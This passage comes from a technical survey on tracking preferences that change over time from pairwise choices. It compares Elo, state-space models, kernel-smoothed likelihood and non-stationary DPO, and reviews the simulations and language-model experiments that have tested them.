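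Tian and colleagues also derive the approximate distribution of their estimates, so the developer can calculate error bars. They point out that no such theory existed for maximum likelihood in the time-varying model.

Updates are also fast. A new comparison between two options changes only two rows of the walk's transition matrix, so for a fixed time of interest, a few matrix operations update the result exactly. When that time moves forward, most kernels change the relative weights of all past comparisons, and the developer has to recalculate everything. Exponentially fading weights are an exception because every old weight shrinks by the same factor, so each pair's win rate stays the same until its next comparison.

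The drawback of that convenience is that a win rate keeps its full influence on the walk even if the two styles were last compared a year ago. Using weighted win counts instead of win rates also solves this problem, because old pairs then count for less as new comparisons of other pairs arrive.

Spectral methods avoid the inverse sigmoid but still have trouble with one-sided win rates. If an option never loses, the walk never leaves it, and all other options get a share of zero. Tian and colleagues prevent this by adding a small probability of jumping to a random option. Their bound for individual options is relative to the largest share, but a utility is the logarithm of a share, so its error depends on the error relative to the option's own share. For the weakest option, that relative error can be larger by a factor of up to e^(2/τ), which also appears in the bound for maximum likelihood.

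### Elo ratings

All the methods so far keep a record of past comparisons, or at least totals for each pair. Elo needs only one number per option. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, give the standard formulas. An option with rating R that meets an opponent with rating R' has the expected score

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R' - R)/400)).

After a comparison, an item's rating R becomes R + K(S - E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the item's predicted probability of winning. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. K sets the step size.

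Suppose the concise style has a rating of 1570, the detailed style has 1500, and K = 20. The expected score of the concise style is 0.599. If it loses, its rating falls by 20 × 0.599, or 12 points, to 1558, and the detailed style rises to 1512. If it wins, it gains 8 points. We convert a rating difference to log odds by dividing it by s = 400/log(10), which is about 174. The original gap of 70 points is 0.40 in log odds, which a loss reduces to 0.26 and a win raises to 0.50. If the concise style wins 60% of the time, these changes cancel on average and the gap stays near 70 points.

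The Elo rule is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. For a single choice, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the log odds is S - E. Elo takes a small step in that direction after every choice, which is stochastic gradient ascent. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the Elo rule and stochastic gradient ascent coincide exactly only for the logistic model.

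The step size plays the same role as the length of the window. According to Szczecinski, the influence of an option's initial rating falls to 37% after about 4s/K of its matches. The variance of a rating after it has settled is about sK/2. For an option with many opponents, both formulas correspond to a window of about 8s/K matches:

| K | Matches until 37% of the initial influence remains | Equivalent window | Standard deviation in points | In log odds |
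|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 139 | 29 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 35 | 69 | 42 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 12 | 23 | 72 | 0.42 |

In simulations with 30 players, the variances were close to these predictions: 1,762 for an average K of 20 (predicted: about 1,740) and 5,807 for K = 60 (predicted: about 5,220).

With only two options, each choice moves both ratings, so the gap adjusts twice as fast and the equivalent window is 4s/K. The developer with one choice a day, whose best window under slow drift was 126 days, would need a K of about 5.5. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) gives 10 to 40 as the typical range of K in chess. Those values would make the estimate much too noisy here.

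### What a fixed step size does

If K stays fixed, the ratings never settle on one value, no matter how long the record is. Cortez and Tossounian prove that the probability distribution of the ratings converges exponentially fast to a unique stable distribution. For small K, the average distance between the ratings and the true skills is at most of order √K, which matches the standard deviation in the table.

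The ratings are also slightly biased, even after a long time. For two options, we can calculate the bias. The expected score must equal the true win probability p on average, since otherwise the ratings would keep moving in one direction. Because the sigmoid is curved, the average gap then has to be a little larger than the true gap. The difference in log odds is about

(2p - 1)V/2,

where V is the variance of the gap, about K/s. This is the same formula as for the bias from inverting a win rate, with the variance written as V. At K = 20, the bias is 0.01 for p = 0.6 and 0.05 for p = 0.9. Random error matters far more, because the gap has a standard deviation of 0.34.

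Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, show that averaging the ratings over time removes most of this noise. They study a version of Elo that limits ratings to a fixed range, and they leave an initial period out of the average. With a suitable step size, the squared error of the averaged ratings shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t matches, apart from logarithmic factors. This is comparable to the best guarantees for methods that analyse all the data at once.

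Their bound contains a factor of e^(4M), where M is the largest absolute log odds rating. On our scale M is about 1/τ, so the factor is about 55 at τ = 1 and 3,000 at τ = 0.5. This factor is smaller than the e^(8M) in the bounds they quote for constrained maximum likelihood, but these are proved bounds, and the methods' actual errors may compare differently.

Both convergence results assume that the true skills never change, so they don't cover the main use of Elo, which is rating players who improve or decline. Averaging the ratings also makes the estimate slower to follow a change, as a longer window does.

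The noise also affects predictions. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti show that without the limit on ratings, an option's predicted win probability is correct on average over its opponents and over time. Individual predictions can still be too confident, because a large rating gap is often partly luck and the true gap tends to be smaller. Szczecinski corrects for this by dividing rating gaps by a larger s when making predictions. In the simulations, the best factor was 1.13 for K = 20 and 1.45 for K = 60, and the correction noticeably improved predictions only for K = 60.

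A rule of thumb from the same work is to call one option better only if the gap is at least √(sK), which gives about 84% confidence. For K = 20, the required gap is 59 points. In March 2026, the gaps between neighbouring players in the top 20 of the international chess ranking were below 20 points, so their order is far from certain.

New options are another weak point, because their ratings depend heavily on the starting value for two to three times the number of matches in the table's second column, or about 70 to 100 matches at K = 20. Szczecinski found that most national teams' ratings had not converged over six years of FIFA's men's football ranking, which uses a version of Elo.

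One-sided comparisons make Elo adjust more slowly but leave its random variation about the same. The average correction to a rating error is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 - p). If an option wins 99% of its comparisons, this slope is 25 times smaller than at even odds, so at K = 20 adjusting takes about 880 matches instead of 35. With a fixed window, one-sided comparisons increase the sampling error and leave the lag about the same.

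### Ratings with uncertainty

Elo uses the same step for an option with ten comparisons and one with ten thousand. State-space models adjust the step to how certain the current estimate is. They assume that utilities follow a random process, usually a random walk, and track both an estimate of each utility and its variance. According to Tian and colleagues, Fahrmeir and Tutz first applied a Bradley–Terry model of this kind to sports results in 1994. The best-known practical system is Glicko, which Mark Glickman developed for chess.

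A simplified version estimates the utility difference between two options, with τ = 1. The current estimate has variance v, and the change in utility from one choice to the next has variance q.

1. Before a new choice, add q to v, because the utility may have moved.
2. After the choice, replace v with 1/(1/v + p(1 - p)), where p is the predicted win probability.
3. Add v(S - p) to the estimate, using the new v.

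Suppose the estimate is 0.405 and the concise style then loses a comparison. The estimate falls by 0.006 if its standard error was 0.10, but by 0.48 if its standard error was 1 because the style is new. Elo with K = 20 lowers the estimate by 0.14 in both cases.

The variance also grows while nobody compares the options. If the utility typically moves by 0.02 a day, q is 0.0004, and a standard error of 0.10 grows to 0.15 after 30 days without data. With one choice a day near even odds, the standard error settles at about 0.20. The steps are then the same size as in Elo with K of about 3.5, so Elo approximates this model when all options have similar amounts of data.

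These error bars include drift, unlike those for a fixed window, but only because the developer has assumed a value for q. If the provider replaces an AI judge overnight and the utility drops by 0.8, the model's standard error will still be about 0.20. Someone who knows about the replacement can increase v by hand that day, and the estimate will then adjust quickly.

When one option almost always wins, p(1 - p) is small, and a new choice barely reduces the variance. At a win probability of 0.99, the standard error in the example settles at 0.45 instead of 0.20. The estimator can't make up for the missing information, but the developer can see from the standard error that the estimate is imprecise.

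### Choosing a method

All of these methods depend on the assumed shape of the choice curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) instead learns the curve from the data, requiring only that it never decreases. The algorithm alternates between updating the ratings and refitting the curve, and it improved predictions and rankings in experiments. However, it assumes constant ratings, and if tastes also change, learning the curve takes more data than most developers will have.

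No method can precisely estimate an option's utilities if all its comparisons are one-sided. The remedy is still a chain of close comparisons, which every method here except Algorithm 1 can use.

Algorithm 1 is good enough for two or three styles that users compare directly and often. Kernel-smoothed maximum likelihood is the safest default when there are more styles and the data are uneven, because it weights each pair correctly and can use single choices. A state-space model is better if estimates must be current after every choice and include error bars.

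| Method | Few options | Sparse comparisons | Streaming data | Error bars | Win rates near 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Good | Poor | Good | Sampling error only | Large errors |
| Log-odds least squares | Good | Only after pooling over time | Good for small sets | Sampling error only | Large errors unless close options link the pair |
| Kernel-smoothed likelihood | Good | Good | Needs refitting | Little theory for changing utilities | Same as least squares |
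| Random walk | Little advantage | Good if weighted by number of wins | Good with fading weights | Yes, for the kernel version | Same as least squares |
| Elo | Good with small K | Slow start | Very good | Rough rule only | Slow adjustment |
| State-space model | Good | Good | Very good | Yes, if the assumed drift is right | Wide error bars |

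## Evidence from simulations and language-model training

Developers usually estimate utilities to act on them, for example to decide which answer to show next. Researchers have proved a theorem and run several simulations and some training experiments on how well this works when preferences change. In nearly all of these tests, they programmed the change themselves.

### From estimates to decisions

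Liu and colleagues' Algorithm 2 turns utility estimates into decisions. In each round, users rank the options they see, and Algorithm 1 estimates the current utilities from the last m rankings. A standard online learning algorithm then treats these estimates as the true utilities and returns a probability for each option, which the assistant uses in the next round.

One such algorithm, multiplicative weights, picks each option with probability proportional to exp(η × the sum of its past estimates), where η is a learning rate. Suppose η is 0.05 and the concise style has had an estimate of 0.4 on each of the past 50 days. Its sum is 20, so the assistant uses the concise style the next day with probability sig(1), or 73%.

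By Theorem 6.2, if users rank every option in every round, then with high probability the regret is at most the algorithm's regret on the estimated utilities plus a term of order P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Using estimates instead of true utilities changes the value of the best option and the value of the learner's choice by at most the estimation error each, so the regret changes by at most twice the summed error. We already know that the best window keeps this sum to order P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). Standard algorithms have a regret of only order √T on the estimates, so the estimation error is the larger term unless the utilities barely change.

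### What exploration costs

If users rank only a few options, which the learner draws from its own probabilities, the added regret rises to order P_T^(1/5) T^(4/5). A learner that has settled on one style almost never shows the others, so it can't notice when they improve. Liu and colleagues therefore make each draw uniformly random with a small probability ε. This leads to three costs over T rounds:

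- Exploration costs up to order εT, because many random draws are poor options.
- Sampling error costs order T/(ε√m). Each option appears in a share of rounds of order ε, and Algorithm 1 needs the option and the reference option together, so only about ε²m rounds in the window are usable.
- Drift costs order mP_T, as before.

The contributions to regret are equal when ε = (P_T/T)^(1/5) and m is of order (T/P_T)^(4/5), which gives the exponents in the theorem. For a fixed P_T, halving the average regret takes 8 times as many rounds with full rankings and 32 times as many with partial ones.

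Part of this difference is avoidable. Independent draws rarely put an option and the reference option in the same round. The learner could instead show the reference option next to one randomly chosen alternative in a share ε of the rounds. About εm rounds would then be usable, and balancing the sources of regret again gives an added regret of order P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). If the estimates used only these rounds, earlier answers would not affect which comparisons enter the window, so the ordinary Hoeffding inequality would apply. The rate is still worse than that of Saha and Gupta's algorithm.

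### Ten million simulated rounds

Theorem 6.2 gives no useful guarantee for records of realistic length. With ten options, full rankings, τ = 1, δ = 0.05 and P_T = √T, the added regret in the bound is about 5.7 per round after ten million rounds, although no learner can lose more than 2 per round.

Liu and colleagues simulated runs of this length, with ten options and temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. They set the total variation to T^0.3, T^0.5 or T^0.7. For each setting, they tried windows of 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 rounds, and exploration rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when users ranked only some options. They ran every combination with ten random seeds and reported the one with the lowest average final regret. Because they chose the window and exploration rate on the same seeds they used for evaluation, a developer who has to fix these values in advance should expect somewhat worse results.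 The paper presents the results as curves, without numerical values.

The simulated drift is also much milder than its total variation suggests. In each round the utilities move in a new random direction, so most of the changes cancel out. If all rounds get similar shares of the variation, we can calculate how far a typical option moves and which windows would suit it at τ = 1 with full rankings:

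| Total variation | Typical net change of an option over the run | Window from Theorem 6.2 | Best window for estimating today's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^0.3, about 126 | 0.01 | 5,200 | 870,000 |
| T^0.5, about 3,200 | 0.3 | 610 | 35,000 |
| T^0.7, about 79,000 | Crosses the range several times | 71 | 1,400 |

The theorem's windows are much shorter because the theorem allows for changes that all go in the same direction. In the first row, the utilities are practically constant. In the last row, even the shortest window Liu and colleagues tried is about 35 times too long for estimating today's utility, and the typical drift error is about 0.3.

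A window that is much too long can still lead to low regret. Each round's utility enters the next m estimates with a weight of about 1/m, so the sum of the estimates eventually includes nearly all of it, but after a delay. Regret compares the learner with the best single option over the whole run, so the learner needs the sums of the utilities rather than their current values. Low regret in these simulations is therefore weak evidence that Algorithm 1 tracks current utilities well.

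Liu and colleagues also simulated users who rank a few options by their running averages. Their Theorem 7.3 covers this case only if total variation grows more slowly than T^(1/3), but they found that regret grew more slowly than T even when total variation grew as T^0.5 or T^0.7. This may be because the simulated drift had random directions, while the theorem has to cover the worst possible drift. The learner in this setting estimates utilities in blocks of at least three million rounds and draws all options equally often until the first block is complete, so it learns nothing during at least the first 30% of the run.

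In another set of simulations, two players repeatedly play a randomly generated game, and each learns from rankings of their own options. Each player's utilities change because the other player is learning, rather than through programmed drift. In all settings, the amount a player could have gained by switching to a single fixed option fell over time. This suggests that the average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no such gain is possible.

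### Routing prompts among four language models

In their most practical test, Liu and colleagues used a router that decides which language model should answer a user. They drew prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, and generated answers with Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The router's average regret fell over time, so its performance approached that of always using the best of the four models.

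In this test, a reward model scored the answers, and the researchers simulated rankings from the running averages of the scores. No person ranked any answers. The scores vary from prompt to prompt, but the mix of prompts stays the same. The test doesn't include a change in taste, such as their earlier example of a user who moves from creative writing to coding.

The test therefore provides no evidence for Theorem 6.2, which is about users who judge by today's utility. It doesn't satisfy the conditions of Theorem 7.3 either, because scores that change with every prompt make total variation grow in proportion to T. It does show that the learner can find a model that is better on average when individual scores fluctuate a lot.

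### Direct preference optimization with fading weights

Son and colleagues use fading weights to train the language model itself. Their starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model learns to earn a high reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to a reference model. For the best possible model under this objective,

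reward of answer y = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the answer. The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. We can therefore read utility differences directly from the language model.

DPO puts this difference into the logistic choice model and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y and a rejected answer y', the loss is

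-log sig(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) - β log(π(y')/π_ref(y'))).

For example, if users pick the concise answer over the detailed one 60% of the time, the difference in utility should be 0.405. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the concise answer's probability to the detailed answer's must then be about 58 times the ratio in the reference model.

Non-stationary DPO multiplies the loss of each comparison by γ^(T-t-1), where t is the time step of the comparison and T is the present. At γ = 0.95, the latest comparisons have weight 1 and those from 50 steps earlier have weight 0.08. With 100 steps and the same amount of data at each, the effective sample size is about 39 steps' worth of data. The weighting requires a time stamp for each comparison but almost no extra computation.

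### The bound for non-stationary DPO

The theory covers language models whose log-probabilities are linear in d fixed features, up to normalisation. Son and colleagues split the error in the fitted parameters into a learning error and a tracking error, which correspond to the sampling and drift terms of Theorem 6.1.

Unlike that theorem, the bound multiplies the tracking error by the ratio of the sigmoid's steepest slope to its flattest. Liu and colleagues avoid this factor because u* always lies between the smallest and largest utilities in the window. Their argument doesn't carry over to several features, because the fitted parameters don't have to lie between the old and new ones.

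The main result concerns the gap in expected reward between the trained model and the best model for current preferences. With n comparisons, it is at most of order

d √B_T / n^(1/4),

up to logarithms, where B_T is an upper limit on the total variation of the parameters. The assumptions are:

- The developer knows B_T and sets γ = 1 - √(B_T/(dT)).
- Features and parameters are bounded, and each time step has a unique best parameter.
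- The reference model's answers are varied enough to reveal every feature.
- Every time step contributes at least a minimum and at most a maximum number of comparisons.

The bound can't hold for every kind of drift these assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay constant throughout the record, then jump just before the developer releases the model. B_T is then a constant, so the bound goes to zero as n grows. But none of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so no method could learn them. The proof in effect spreads the total drift evenly over the record, and the result is credible only for that case.

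For evenly spread drift, we can improve the rate with a different γ. Leaving out constants, the bound is

√(1 - γ) + B_T/(T(1 - γ)).

This is the same trade-off as a/√m + vm, with 1/(1 - γ) as the window m and B_T/T as the drift per step v. The recommended γ gives a window of order √T, which is too short. Setting 1 - γ = (B_T/T)^(2/3) balances the two terms and improves the rate from n^(-1/4) to the familiar n^(-1/3).

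### A synthetic test

Son and colleagues first tested the method on 2,000 simulated comparisons, 20 at each of 100 time steps. The model had eight parameters, whose true values stayed constant for 33 steps, rotated to new values over the next 33 and stayed there for the rest.

Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 80% of new choices correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. The theoretical formula gives a γ of about 0.94 here, which is within that range. A hard window of 33 steps reached about the same accuracy but took more training steps, and longer windows did worse because they included outdated choices.

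The schedule favours methods that forget older choices, because the last third of the record already reflects the final preferences and a developer can discard the rest without losing much. Preferences that were still changing at the end would be a harder test.

### Tests on Llama-2-7B

The language-model experiments use Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, and train only a small set of added weights. Son and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the trained model's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer, so guessing gives 50%.

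The first dataset is based on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. The simulated preferences shift gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, while methods that ignore time stayed around 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help noticeably, although a more capable model might make better use of dates.

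The survey answers are real, but no country's opinion changed in this way. Son and colleagues also kept only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. Real opinion shifts would include many smaller differences, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

In the second experiment, one reward model labels the early comparisons and a different one labels the later ones. The switch happens at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and the test uses the new labels. With γ = 0.95, we can calculate how much of the training weight falls on them:

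| Switch at step | Share of comparisons with new labels | Share of weight in non-stationary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If the two reward models disagree about every pair and the switch comes at step 81, 80% of the labels are the opposite of the correct answers in the test. Ordinary DPO then learns the old preferences. Non-stationary DPO gives most of its weight to the new labels, and its accuracy stayed above 50% in every setting. The gap in accuracy between the methods reached about 20 percentage points. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, the two methods performed about equally well.

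The third experiment switches from a reward for helpfulness to one for safety, on prompts from HH-RLHF. Non-stationary DPO again did better, especially when the switch came late. But Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known time of the switch, which gave the old labels less than 1% of the weight. A developer who knew when the switch happened could discard the old data. When the reward changed gradually, the method was more than 10 points more accurate than ordinary DPO, though its accuracy depended on γ.

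On data without drift, both methods performed about equally well. The exact accuracies may not carry over to current models, which are far more capable than Llama-2-7B. But the failure comes from the labels, so a stronger model trained mostly on outdated choices would probably learn outdated preferences too.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A user who starts to prefer detailed answers probably still wants them to be correct. A window or fading weights would discard old evidence about both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a learner that forgets more selectively. It predicts how a user will rate each answer and tracks its uncertainty about different features. When its prediction error exceeds the recent average for that user, it increases its uncertainty only about that answer's features, then explores answers with those features again.

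They tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The learner picks one of four answers and sees only that answer's rating. To create drift, the researchers turned some users' ratings upside down after the initial training, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The average ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, were:

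| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | Updates without exploration | No updates | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When 50% of the users had changed, updating the model added 0.060 to the score, and the full PEARL method added another 0.040, including 0.025 from selective forgetting. Most of the benefit therefore came from continuing to learn. When 75% of the users had changed, the model without updates did worse than random choice. Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and the simpler learner without exploration scored 0.684, so exploration lowered the score only slightly.

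The researchers also tried a less abrupt change, which happened quickly over three passes through the data and then stopped. PEARL outscored the learner without exploration by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, nearly the same lead as after the sudden inversion.

Sliding windows did badly. When half of the users had changed, the best window scored 0.560. It covered the latest 1,000 interactions, less than one per user, so it was probably too short for learning individual tastes. Mild fading weights did about as well as the version of PEARL without selective forgetting. The poor window scores are a reason not to share one short window among many users, but they don't show that windows are unsuitable for estimating the utility of a few styles.

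PEARL's method for detecting change would also work poorly with pairwise choices. Suppose the model predicts that a user picks the concise style 60% of the time. If the prediction is right, the average distance between it and the choice (recorded as 1 or 0) is 0.48. If the true probability falls to 40%, the distance rises only to 0.52. Ratings provide much more information per answer, but even with ratings the learner increases its uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so it must often be reacting to chance variation.

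*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) studies how to tailor summaries of product reviews to users whose tastes change. The system estimates how much a user cares about aspects such as durability or ease of use, and updates the estimate using a score for each summary. Drift is defined as the sum of the round-to-round changes in the user's preferences, much like P_T. The feedback for the learning system is simulated using Amazon reviews. In a separate study, people preferred summaries written for a given scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. This result supports tailoring summaries to a reader, but the study did not test whether the system can follow a reader whose interests change.

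### Drift in real choices

Some of these experiments use real opinions or ratings, but none of them contains a naturally occurring change in taste:

| Test | Feedback | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, simulations | Simulated rankings | Programmed random movement, or the other player's learning |
| Liu and colleagues, routing | Rankings simulated from a reward model's scores | No change in taste |
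| Son and colleagues, opinions | Choices simulated from survey answers | Programmed shift between countries |
| Son and colleagues, reward models | Labels from reward models | Programmed switch or gradual shift |
| Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy | Human ratings | Researchers inverted the ratings |
| Votes on Chatbot Arena | Human choices | Observed |
| AI judges over time and across versions | AI verdicts and scores | Observed |

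The last two rows refer to the measurements in the first section. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend in 2024, and the 95% confidence interval excludes average trends of more than about 0.26 percentage points a month. Near even odds, a trend of that size would change the log odds by about 0.01 a month, compared with 0.06 in our running example.

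If users' tastes drifted that slowly, a service with 200 choices a day could use a window of about 14,000 choices, or ten weeks, instead of the 4,300 we calculated earlier. However, the trend is an average over many pairs of models, so changes in preferences for particular styles could have cancelled out.

The votes also can't show whether individuals changed their minds. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy point out that the votes have no persistent user IDs, so a change in taste looks the same as a change in who votes. This matters for an assistant that adapts to each person, but not for a developer who wants to know what current users prefer on average.

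The observed changes in AI judges are closer to sudden jumps than to steady drift, which favours restarting the estimate after each new version and using a long window between versions.

Developers can measure drift in their own users by showing the same pairs of answers at regular intervals. With 1,000 choices a month near even odds, the difference in log odds between two months has a standard error of about 0.09. The drift in our example adds up to 0.36 in six months, which would be easy to detect. At the upper limit from Chatbot Arena, the six-month change would be only about 0.06, and each of the two months would need about 20,000 choices for that change to equal three standard errors.
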